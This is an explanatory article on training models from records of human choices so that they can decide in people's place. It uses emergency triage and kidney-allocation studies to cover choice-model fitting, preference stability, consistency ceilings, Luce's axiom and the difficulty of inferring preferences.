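# Training a model on records of human choices so that it can choose in people's place

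## What it means to learn a decision-maker from its decisions

A choice model is a statistical model that gives the probability that a person will choose each available option. Researchers fit one to a choice record, a stored set of decisions that includes the options, the circumstances and the person's choice for each decision. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, trace formal models of human decisions back almost 300 years. Economists use them to explain how people choose between goods or services, psychologists use them to test theories of how people weigh risk, and engineers now train neural networks on the same kind of data. Once a model predicts well, an obvious next step is to let it choose, which replaces a person with a prediction of what that person would do. An accurate prediction does not guarantee that the replacement will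 work.

### A clinic's record

In a hospital emergency department, a triage nurse gives each arriving patient an urgency level, and whenever a physician comes free, somebody has to decide which waiting patient goes in next. Ding, Park and colleagues analysed more than 186,000 admissions to four departments around Vancouver between April 2013 and November 2014 in *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*. All four used a Canadian scale that runs from level 1 (resuscitation) to level 5 (non-urgent). The scale sets target waits, 15 minutes for level 2 and 30 for level 3, but contains no rule about whom to call next, so staff used their discretion. When at least one patient of each level was waiting, they called a level-3 patient ahead of a level-2 patient 57.1% of the time. However, level-3 patients outnumbered level-2 patients by roughly three to one, so staff may well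 have favoured the more urgent patient when equal numbers of each were waiting.

In one invented entry, two patients are waiting. A 62-year-old woman with chest pain, level 2, has waited 10 minutes. A 30-year-old man with abdominal pain, level 3, has waited 70 minutes. For the last call of the physician's shift, the nurse calls the man.

The nurse had information that the record lacks. *Who Is Next* (Li, Sun and Hong, 2021) describes a similar model fitted to data from a hospital in Alberta, where staff chose patients using a terminal that showed details missing from the researchers' data, such as vital signs. If the nurse passed over the woman because her pulse and blood pressure looked steady, a model fitted without those readings will attribute the choice to something else, most likely the man's long wait.

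### Fitting a model and scoring it

Ding and colleagues used a conditional logit, a standard model in economics since the 1970s. It gives each waiting patient $j$ a score $V_j$, computed from the patient's wait, triage level, complaint and so on, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(V_j)}{\sum_{p}\exp(V_p)}$$

The sum runs over everyone in the waiting room. If the woman's score is 1.0 and the man's is 1.4, the model's probability that the nurse calls the man is about 0.60. Training adjusts the weights inside $V$ to maximize the joint probability of the calls that staff actually made.

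The usual measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, averaged over decisions. Lower is better. A model with no basis for choosing between two patients gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The model above, which gave the man 0.60, scores 0.511 on this entry. It would have scored 0.105 if it had given him 0.9, and 4.605 if it had confidently favored the other patient and given him only 0.01. Because confident errors raise the average so much, models score better when their probabilities match real frequencies.

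Blind guessing among $k$ options scores ln $k$. A score of 0.8 is therefore worse than guessing with two patients in the room (0.693) but much better than guessing with five (1.609). *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists the chance level beside its results for this reason. On one two-option task, its language models, fine-tuned on human behaviour, scored between 0.38 and 0.53 against a chance level of 0.69. Those scores correspond to a typical probability of 0.59 to 0.68 on the option the person took, which is well above a coin flip but far from certainty. When an answer runs to several tokens (the words or word-pieces that a language model handles), *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) adds up the values for each token, so totals for long and short answers are not comparable.

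A flexible model can achieve low error on its training decisions by memorising them, so researchers test it on held-out decisions, which are kept out of training. In the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition, which Ho and Griffiths describe, entrants received human choice rates for 90 pairs of gambles and had to predict the rates for new pairs. Models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 training pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better, and with more than 10,000 pairs an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory.

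If a clinic splits its records at random, the same patients end up in both the training and test sets, because a patient whom the nurse passes over at noon is usually still waiting at five past. Holding back the final months of decisions, or all the decisions from one hospital, makes a harder and more useful test.

### Predicting, acting and scoring

Developers can train three kinds of model on choice data: a choice model that predicts, an imitator that acts and a reward model that scores. The clinic's choice model predicts that the nurse will probably call the man. A manager might use this prediction to estimate waiting times, but it doesn't change what happens to either patient.

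Training a model to do what people did in the same situation is called imitation, or behavioural cloning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as ordinary supervised learning, with situations as inputs and people's actions as labels, and *Physical AI* (2026) gives its training objective as the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. This is the same quantity as before, so the same trained weights can serve as both the choice model and the imitator. The imitator also needs a rule for turning probabilities into an action. If it always takes the most probable option, the clinic's imitator calls the man in every time such a pair comes up, even though the nurses did so only three times in five. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it keeps the nurses' mix of choices, including whatever part of it was due to carelessness.

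A reward model scores how good an output is. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reward modelling as turning people's rankings into a numerical reward that can guide the training of another system. Developers use this approach because, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains, people struggle to write down an objective for a complex task but can often recognise a good result. In the clinic, senior nurses might compare pairs of proposed queue orders. A reward model trained on their comparisons would then score new orders, and developers would train a scheduling program to earn high scores. That program could settle on orders no nurse had ever used, because its training rewards high scores, not similarity to past decisions.

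### Without human input

"Without human input" can mean at least three things: no one answers at the moment of decision, no one collects new human labels, or no one checks the result.

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if an organisation reaches it with "no meaningful human involvement". The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The data protection regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), uses the same test. The word "meaningful" leaves room for argument about whether a nurse who clicks "accept" on every suggestion without looking is involved enough. For the intelligence services, the Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence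 it. On that wording, a system with a veto button that nobody ever presses would seem to fall outside the category.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes systems in which an AI evaluator replaces the human annotator. The evaluator picks the better of two outputs, and these comparisons train a reward model. This costs much less than paying people, but any bias or overconfidence in the evaluator can distort the result, so many developers keep some human supervision.

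Checking a decision comes after taking it, and the UK Act keeps the two separate. Even when a machine alone takes a significant decision using someone's personal data, the organisation must let that person obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

A system can meet one of these descriptions and fail the others. Suppose the clinic's imitator makes decisions about patients overnight, with no person involved, and a physician reviews them all in the morning. If the physician's corrections go into next month's training data, the clinic is also collecting new labels. At another clinic, a nurse makes every decision with advice from last year's model, but nobody audits the model or collects new labels to retrain it. Either clinic could claim to run its model without human input, because each leaves out at least one kind of human involvement.

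### Three standards of success

Suppose the imitator is given the invented entry and calls the man. Its choice is right if we judge it by what people did, because the nurse also called him.

The record doesn't show why the nurse chose the man or that the woman was having a heart attack. The next day, the nurse explains that his case looked quick and the physician wanted to get home, and she would not defend the choice. The imitator's call still matches what she did, but it doesn't match what she would endorse on reflection, meaning with time to think and her reasons laid out in front of her. It was also a poor choice, because choosing well in an emergency department means getting care first to the people whom delay would harm most.

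Ding and colleagues found that emergency department staff were more likely to pick a less complicated patient at the last call of a physician's shift, and suggested that they were sparing the physician overtime. They dropped those calls, about 8% of the data, from their analysis. A model trained to imitate the staff with those calls included would learn to do the same. Staff also gave patients more priority the longer they waited, but only up to a point near the official target wait. Beyond that point, waiting longer raised a patient's priority little or not at all for most triage levels. Ding and colleagues think this may leave some patients with unjustifiably long waits, which would continue under a model that imitated the staff accurately.

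Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give a more general reason to distinguish what people do from what they endorse. People systematically depart from their own aims, for instance when the framing of a question changes their answer, and they construct their preferences from reasons and values that their choices alone don't reveal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding an AI system to the norms of its role instead, such as those of a triage nurse, which don't take the physician's dinner into account.

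A nurse can also stand by a decision that turned out to be wrong, because it was reasonable given the information she had. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared nurses' scores on the main American triage scale with the care that patients went on to need, across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals. They judged 32.2% of the scores wrong. Nurses overestimated urgency in 28.9% of visits and underestimated it in 3.3%, yet their scores identified only 65.9% of critically ill patients. Nurses can't know at triage what care a patient will need, so some of these errors were reasonable at the time. A model that matched the nurses perfectly would repeat all of the errors, whether or not they were reasonable.

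A model can look better or worse depending on the standard used to judge it. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the notes from 114,052 pairs of children's visits and asked which child in each pair was the more urgent case. They used the off-the-shelf OpenAI model without training it on the hospitals' records. It agreed with the clinicians' triage scores on 73% of pairs. They then scored both the model and the clinicians against what happened to the children. The clinicians' scores did better on hospital admission, 91% to 85%, but the model did at least as well on length of intensive care and on death within 30 days. The model may have had information that the triage nurse lacked, because staff wrote the notes later in the visit, and the comparison on deaths rests on only 217 pairs.

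### When the situations change

Held-out decisions usually come from the same clinic and conditions as the training decisions. Distribution shift is a difference between the recorded situations and those the model meets in use, and some of it comes from the world. In the Vancouver departments, physicians were the bottleneck. In the Alberta hospital, beds could also run short. Li and colleagues found that when admitted patients blocked enough beds there, staff began to favour patients they expected to send home. A model trained only on Vancouver's record would have had little chance to learn that habit.

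An imitator also causes distribution shift by acting. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that later situations depend on earlier actions, so a model with a small error in the situations people created may have a large error in the ones it creates. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that these errors compound because a deviation leads to an unfamiliar situation, where the model is less accurate and deviates further. Suppose the clinic's imitator favours patients who have waited a long time slightly more than the nurses do. Level-2 patients accumulate, and by midnight six of them are in the waiting room. The nurses never let such a queue form, so the record contains no example of how to clear one. A high score for predicting the nurses' next call in queues they had managed is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do with this one.

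Anyone who wants a model to make the waiting-room decisions therefore has three questions to answer. Can a model that predicts people's choices well also make those choices with no person involved? What must be true of people's preferences for that to work, starting with whether they stay stable long enough for a model to learn them? And when does imitation stop working because knowing what people decided no longer helps anyone decide what to do?

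## Collecting choices and checking that they are stable

A stable preference is a ranking of options that stays the same over time, however the question is worded and whatever other options are present. If the clinic's nurses have stable preferences about whom to call next, their past choices are good evidence of their future ones. If they don't, a model can fit last year's calls closely and still be wrong about what the same nurses would do tomorrow with the same two patients. An ordinary choice record can't show whether preferences are stable, because it rarely contains the same choice twice.

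### What to record

A record should contain every option on offer, including the ones the person rejected. The conditional logit can learn nothing from a log that lists only the chosen patients, because the log doesn't show which other patients could have been chosen.

The record should also contain whatever the person could see when choosing, which is harder to arrange, as the missing vital signs in Alberta showed. Suppose that nurses choose between two patients entirely by pulse, but the record leaves pulse out. Suppose also that the patient who has waited longer has the worse pulse in 70% of pairs, because some people deteriorate in the waiting room. A model fitted to this record gives the longer-waiting patient a 0.70 probability of being chosen. It predicts held-out choices from the same clinic with 70% accuracy, but this test does not reveal that the nurses were ignoring the wait. Then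 the clinic starts treating people while they wait, and the link between a long wait and a bad pulse disappears. The nurses choose as they did before, but the model is now right only half the time, and a larger record from before the change would not have prevented this.

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the cases, because respondents then know only what the screen shows them. Several groups have asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Researchers still have to decide which facts to show. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation, notes that members of the public treat some non-medical facts as morally relevant, such as a patient's criminal record or number of dependents. If a survey left these out, some respondents might guess at them, and the record would again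 lack something they had used to choose.

It also matters who made each choice. Suppose one nurse always calls the more urgent patient and another always calls the one who has waited longer. When these rules conflict, a model trained on their pooled choices will give each patient a probability of about 0.5, as if both nurses were undecided, although each is perfectly predictable. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) makes this objection to an earlier system by Freedman and colleagues, which combined every survey respondent's comparisons into a single set of scores for patients. That approach assumes that people broadly agree, but the respondents' preferences varied widely. Developers can always pool the data later, but they can fit separate models only if each record identifies the chooser.

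### Three checks

The simplest way to check whether choices are stable is to ask the same question again. The same pair of patients will hardly ever appear twice in a real waiting room, so a developer has to create the repeats, perhaps by giving nurses written cases and including some of them again a few days later. Mixing the repeated cases with new ones and rearranging the details makes nurses less likely to recognise a case and repeat their answer from memory.

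Another check is to change something that shouldn't matter. A nurse with a stable preference gives the same answer when the two patients swap sides of the screen, or when a form describes a treatment by its survival rate instead of its death rate. How people are asked to respond can also matter. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) replicated in Las Vegas a result from laboratory studies of college students. People would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. A model trained on those prices would make different choices from one trained on the choices.

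Transitivity checks test whether a person's answers to different questions are consistent. A person who prefers x to y and y to z has transitive preferences only if they also prefer x to z. The conditional logit assumes transitivity because it gives each option one score, and the option with the higher score is always the more likely choice. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

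### Tversky's lotteries

The best-known test of transitivity is an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, describe the design and reanalyse the results. Tversky used five simple lotteries, a to e. From each lottery to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by one in 24. He suspected that people would ignore such a small difference in the odds and choose the bigger prize, but would choose the better odds when the difference was large. Someone who did this would choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

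He first screened 18 students and kept the eight who showed this pattern. These eight then chose between the lotteries in each of the ten possible pairs, 20 times per pair, over five weekly sessions. He mixed in other choices to disguise the repeats, and at the end of each session the students played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

People offered the same pair of lotteries repeatedly don't always choose the same one, so Tversky counted a student as preferring x to y if the student chose x at least half the time. He reported that five of the eight students had significantly intransitive preferences. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found a flaw in his statistical test. With a corrected test, only one student's preferences were significantly intransitive.

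The definition also has a problem, which *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates with a story about a student called Jim. Three times a week, Jim offers his advisor a choice of two places to meet. She chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She is choosing the place nearest to where she taught that day, and she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, but Jim's record doesn't include her location, so her choices appear to form a cycle and she looks irrational.

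Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a test that allows a person's ranking to vary from one occasion to the next, as long as it is transitive each time. Write $P_{xy}$ for the probability that the person chooses x over y. Every set of three options must then satisfy

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

Suppose another advisor chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Each preference is absent 10% of the time, so he must hold both at least 80% of the time. If his rankings are transitive, he must also prefer A to C whenever he holds both. So if he chooses A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain his choices. The formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is over the limit of 1. For Jim's advisor it gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1.

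Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 data sets from earlier studies that compared choices across people. Only four broke the limit by a statistically significant margin, about as many as chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues also point out that these experiments usually didn't let people say that two options were equally good. People who are indifferent choose each option about half the time, and small samples of such choices easily produce apparent cycles.

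Ranyard and colleagues disagree that intransitivity is so rare. They reanalysed Tversky's data and six replications, and found that about 30% of participants showed cycles of the kind his theory predicts. A transitive model also fitted the choices of a third of these participants, which leaves about one in five of all participants with clear evidence of intransitive preferences. That rate is high, but Tversky designed the lotteries to produce cycles, and some of the studies fully analysed only selected participants. A developer with an ordinary choice record should expect fewer real cycles, and should check whether the record omits a circumstance that explains a cycle before concluding that the cycle is real.

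Passing the test doesn't show that someone has thought carefully, either. Many of the transitive participants seem to have looked only at the prize or only at the odds, and anyone who follows such a simple rule will choose consistently.

### Asking about the same kidney patients again

Most surveys used to teach a system people's moral preferences include each question only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether that is enough. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. Each session contained 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers had designed three of these to be easy and three to divide opinion.

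In the larger study, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the divisive pairs. One divisive pair was a choice between a patient who would gain 20 years of life and a patient who would gain only 10 but had an elderly dependent and had waited two years longer. Participants split 53 to 47 on this pair. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six repeated pairs.

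Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this. A pop-up asked participants in the larger study to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer over their unusual answers, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair just described. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and participants changed their answers more often when these weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for learning a person's preferences, because close calls are the most informative about where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other.

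Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person, trained on different sessions, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Some disagreement was inevitable because each model had only about 60 answers to learn from. To find out how much, the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule and trained models on those. These models agreed 89% of the time, so only the gap of about nine percentage points is evidence that people changed how they decided.

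*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, released November 2025) reports a much larger version. There were 1,410 participants, but the results cover only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 people completed all five. People who keep coming back may be more careful than those who drop out, so choices in the full group could well be less stable.

Each session again had 60 pairs. The patients differed in up to eight features, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, drinking, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, so a participant who completed five sessions answered each of them ten times. In two of these pairs, one patient was better on seven of the eight features. In another two, each patient was better on two features and they tied on the other four. In the last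 two, each patient was better on four. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and the side of the screen on which each patient appeared. This makes a repeated pair harder to recognise, but it also means that participants who habitually pick the left-hand patient when torn would appear unstable in their choices.

They used two main measures. Response stability is the share of times that a participant gave their more common answer to a repeated pair:

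$$RS = \frac{\text{number of times the participant gave their more common answer}}{\text{number of times the participant saw the pair}}$$

Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least when one patient was better on almost everything. The true rates for the hardest pairs are probably somewhat higher, because the measure overstates stability when people answer only a few times. Someone who flipped a coin for each of six answers would score about 0.66 on average, since one side usually comes up more often by luck.

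Model stability measures whether a participant's way of deciding has changed. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from one session, did the same for another session, and ran both models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They then corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

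Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. A value of 1 means that the models always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The correction for chance doesn't remove the disagreement caused by fitting each model to so few answers, which Boerstler and colleagues had estimated with their fixed rule.

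Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on each measure. The stable group, 147 people, was stable on both measures, and the unstable group, 153 people, was unstable on both. The rest were stable on only one. To see how instability affects prediction, they trained two kinds of neural network separately for each person, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers combined. With one of the personal networks, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. With GPT-2 the gap was only 5 points, partly because GPT-2 did worse than the personal networks with every group, including the stable one.

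The models also went out of date within about two weeks. Keswani and colleagues trained each personal network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the unstable group, errors tended to grow with the number of questions since training. The increase was significant for networks trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, but not quite for those trained on the second.

### The consistency ceiling

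Some of those errors were unavoidable because people sometimes answer the same question differently. This inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be. A developer can estimate that limit, called the consistency ceiling, from repeated questions.

Suppose a nurse answers a set of two-option cases twice, a week apart, and her two answers agree 80% of the time. Assume that she has a favoured option in each case and takes it with the same probability $p$ every time, and that her lapses are independent, so that a lapse in the first week makes one in the second neither more nor less likely. Her answers agree when she takes the favoured option both times or the other option both times:

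$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.80$$

Solving this gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.80 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.89$$

A perfect predictor always predicts the nurse's favoured option, so it is right whenever she chooses that option, which is 89% of the time. Using her previous answer as the prediction is right only 80% of the time, because that answer is itself a lapse 11% of the time. A good model can avoid copying those lapses by averaging over many answers. A model that predicts her choices with 85% accuracy therefore does better than her previous answer would, but is still four points below the ceiling.

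An imitator that chose at random with exactly her probabilities would match her next answer only 80% of the time, because it would lapse as often as she does but not on the same occasions.

The same calculation gives a ceiling for other rates of agreement:

| How often two answers agree | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 72% |
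| 50% | 50% |

Response stability is the wrong number to put into this formula, because Boerstler and Keswani measure it as the share of a person's answers that match the one they favour. A response stability of 80% therefore means a ceiling of about 80%, and two answers from such a person would agree only 68% of the time. On the three divisive pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, no model that predicted one fixed answer per participant for each pair could have scored more than about 87%, which would have been a poor score on the easy pairs.

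The ceiling also explains part of the gap that Keswani and colleagues found between stable and unstable participants. Someone who departs from their usual answer one time in five is harder to predict than someone who does so one time in twenty, even for a model that has learned both people's preferences perfectly. So a higher error rate for the unstable group doesn't by itself show that the models learned that group's preferences badly.

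The calculation goes wrong if the lapses aren't independent. If the nurse remembers her first answer and repeats it, her answers will agree more often than if she judged the case afresh each time, and the estimated ceiling will be too high. Repeating a case within the same shift has a similar effect, because any mood or tiredness that swayed her the first time is probably still affecting her.

A lasting change has the opposite effect. Suppose she chooses patient A five times in the first week and patient B five times in the second. Her choices are evenly split overall, so the ceiling appears to be 50%, but a model that follows her recent answers would be wrong only once, at the switch. Similarly, someone who doesn't know where Jim's advisor is teaching can predict her choice between two places only two-thirds of the time, while someone with her timetable can predict it every time. The ceiling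 therefore depends on what the predictor knows, and adding a missing circumstance to the record can raise it.

Averaging over easy and hard questions also makes the estimated ceiling too high. If answers agree 100% of the time on half the questions and 60% on the rest, the average is 80%, and the formula gives 89%. Applying it to each half separately gives 100% and 72%, which average to 86%. Developers should therefore estimate the ceiling for each question, or at least for groups of similar questions, but this takes more repeats than most records contain.

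### Noise or a change of mind

When a nurse changes her answer about a case, a system that acts for her should follow the new answer if she has learned something or thought harder about the case, but ignore it if she changed it because she was tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer often can't tell which has happened from her choices alone.

Suppose the nurse sees the same written case repeatedly, and calls the abdominal pain patient all through March but the chest pain patient all through April. She may have read about missed heart attacks and decided she had been taking them too lightly. Or she may have started working nights, and now picks the patient with the higher triage level because it takes less thought. The recorded choices are the same either way, so no statistical analysis of them can separate the two explanations.

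Answers that flip back and forth look more like noise than a single lasting switch does. But even a lasting switch may not be the result of careful thought. In the kidney study, the participants whose answers to repeated pairs were most stable came to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better evidence of their preferences. Or they may have grown tired of weighing eight features at once, and then their earlier answers would be the better evidence. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations and can't rule out either.

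The unstable participants are also hard to interpret. They used many features throughout, and those who were unstable on both measures also kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. They may not have formed a preference yet, or they may have treated every case as a new problem. Keswani and colleagues argue that instability isn't just random noise, because people changed their answers more often when they found a pair difficult, used more features or took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weak support for this, because pure noise would also produce more changes on difficult pairs. When someone rates two patients almost equally, a small random variation is enough to reverse the choice.

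*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes preferences between actions from the values behind them. A nurse could value fairness as much as before but change her view of which patient it favours. Her choices would then change, and a developer who saw only the choices might wrongly conclude that she had stopped caring about fairness.

Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer needs to know why people's choices changed before deciding how to train the model. If people changed their minds for good reasons, giving more weight to their latest choices will help. If their answers vary at random, doing so throws away useful data and fits the model to whatever they happened to say last. A training method designed to tolerate noisy answers would then work better. A system that already advises people or acts for them may also have caused the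 change.

They recommend collecting reasons as well as choices, though their own data suggest that reasons need checking too. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those whose choices depended on only a few features tended to name more than they appeared to use. These participants may have described how they thought they ought to decide.

A more direct approach is to show the nurse her two conflicting answers and ask which she stands by. She might say that the earlier one was a mistake, that something has changed since, or that both still seem reasonable. The record should keep both answers, their dates and her explanation. A developer can then train on the answers she endorses and still see how often she wavers.

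The nurse may also say she has no preference between the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent can give different answers on different days without being inconsistent. A form that forces a choice hides her indifference, so it should let her record a tie. The patients will still care which of them is chosen, though, and a clinic that lets the model decide will need a rule for ties, which can't be learned from the nurse's choices.

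## Deciding what the choices are assumed to reveal

Suppose the clinic has a good record of the nurse's choices, including every option, everything she could see and her comments on the answers she changed. The clinic can use it to train a system to imitate her, or it can try preference inference, which means working out what she was aiming at so that a system can pursue it even where she chose badly.

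A model can learn to imitate people's choices as long as those choices are regular. If nurses reliably pick an easy patient for the last call of a physician's shift, the model can learn to do the same without anyone deciding whether this is a considered policy, a kindness to the physician or a lapse.

Preference inference requires someone to decide which of the nurse's choices were mistakes, because a system that pursues her aims has to depart from her choices wherever she chose badly. The system should stop making the last calls if they were lapses, but continue if nurses make them because they think tired physicians are dangerous. The recorded calls are the same in both cases, so the developer needs a theory of how people err, which is an account of how a person's wants turn into actions, including mistaken ones. Many developers adopt such a theory without noticing, because it comes with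 the formula they fit.

### The rule behind the scores

The conditional logit assumes Luce's choice axiom, from a 1959 book by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) states the axiom in terms of ratios. If someone is nine times as likely to choose tea as coffee, she should still be nine times as likely to choose tea as coffee when water is added to the menu. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

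The formula follows from the axiom in a few steps. Write $P_S(x)$ for the probability that a person picks option $x$ from a set $S$, and assume that every option has some chance. Choose one option $r$ as a reference and define

$$v(x) = \frac{P_S(x)}{P_S(r)}$$

By the axiom, this ratio is the same in every set that contains $x$ and $r$, so $v(x)$ belongs to the option and doesn't depend on the menu. Within any such set, $P_S(x) = v(x)\,P_S(r)$. The probabilities must sum to 1, so $P_S(r)$ equals 1 divided by the sum of all the $v$ values, and

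$$P_S(x) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} v(y)}$$

This is Luce's rule. It also holds for sets without $r$, because adding $r$ would leave the other ratios unchanged. Writing $V_x$ for the natural logarithm of $v(x)$ turns it into the conditional logit that Ding and colleagues fitted to their waiting rooms. With only two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry rule:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_x - V_y)}}$$

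Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee nine times in ten. The odds are 9 to 1, so the difference between the two scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. Only the difference matters, because scores of 2.2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 102.2 and 100. If she also chooses coffee over water three times in four, those odds are 3 to 1, and the rule predicts that she will choose tea over water at 27 to 1, or 96% of the time, although nobody has offered her that pair. Given all three drinks, the rule predicts that she will choose tea 87% of the time, coffee 10% and water 3%.

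The Bradley–Terry rule can also be derived by assuming that the appeal of each drink varies randomly from moment to moment and that the person takes whichever appeals more at the time. The rule follows if the variation has a Gumbel distribution, which is a slightly lopsided bell curve. If the variation has a normal distribution instead, the result is an older model named after Thurstone and Mosteller, which predicts that she would choose tea over water 97.5% of the time. A researcher would need to offer her that pair more than a thousand times to tell the two models' predictions apart, so the choice between them hardly matters for this purpose.

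### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom fails when some options are near-copies of each other. In the standard example, from transport economics, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds an identical service with blue buses. She doesn't care about the colour, so she should still drive half the time and split her other journeys between the two buses. But the axiom implies that she remains as likely to drive as to take the red bus. Since she is also equally likely to take either bus, each option has a probability of one third, and her predicted driving falls from half of her journeys to a third. Normally distributed noise leads to the same prediction if the noise in each option is independent of the noise in the others.

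Many patients in a waiting room have nearly the same complaint. Suppose a nurse is evenly torn between a woman with chest pain and a man with a sprained ankle, and three more people with sprained ankles arrive. If she first decides whether to take the serious case or a quick one, she will still call the woman half the time. A model trained on her choices between the first two patients predicts that she will call the woman one time in five.

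A developer who infers preferences from the scores can also err in the other direction. In the crowded room, the nurse calls the woman half the time and each ankle patient one time in eight. A model fitted to those calls gives the woman four times the probability of any one ankle patient and a score 1.4 higher, although the nurse is undecided when she sees only the two of them.

A survey that offers only pairs can't reveal this problem, so developers should include some larger sets of options. Economists often use a nested logit, which models the choice of a group first and then the choice within it, but someone still has to decide which patients belong in the same group.

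### Three people with one record

Even when the formula predicts perfectly, reading the score difference of 2.2 as the strength of a preference takes a further assumption. Machine-learning researchers often write the rule in a form called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give as

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is how much the person can expect to value the result of choice $c$, and $\beta$ is how reliably she acts on what she values. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always choosing what she values most. The tea record determines only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value. She may value tea 2.2 more than coffee with $\beta = 1$, or 22 more with $\beta = 0.1$. She could also value coffee 2.2 more than tea with $\beta = -1$, which would mean she mostly chooses what she values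 less.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation removes this ambiguity. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her policy $\pi$ is what she does in every situation, and a planner and reward function together fit her behavior if $p(R) = \pi$. They show that even an observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly can't rule out any reward function, because a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given makes all of them fit.

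At least three different people could have produced the tea record:

| What she wants | How she chooses | How often she takes tea | What a system acting for her should pour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Nearly rationally, with a slip one time in ten | 90% | Tea |
| Coffee | Wrongly, nine times in ten | 90% | Coffee |
| Neither in particular | By habit | 90% | Whichever is easier |

An imitator that samples from its probabilities pours tea nine times in ten for all three rows, so its developer never has to find out which row describes her. A system that infers her preferences has to choose which row to treat as correct.

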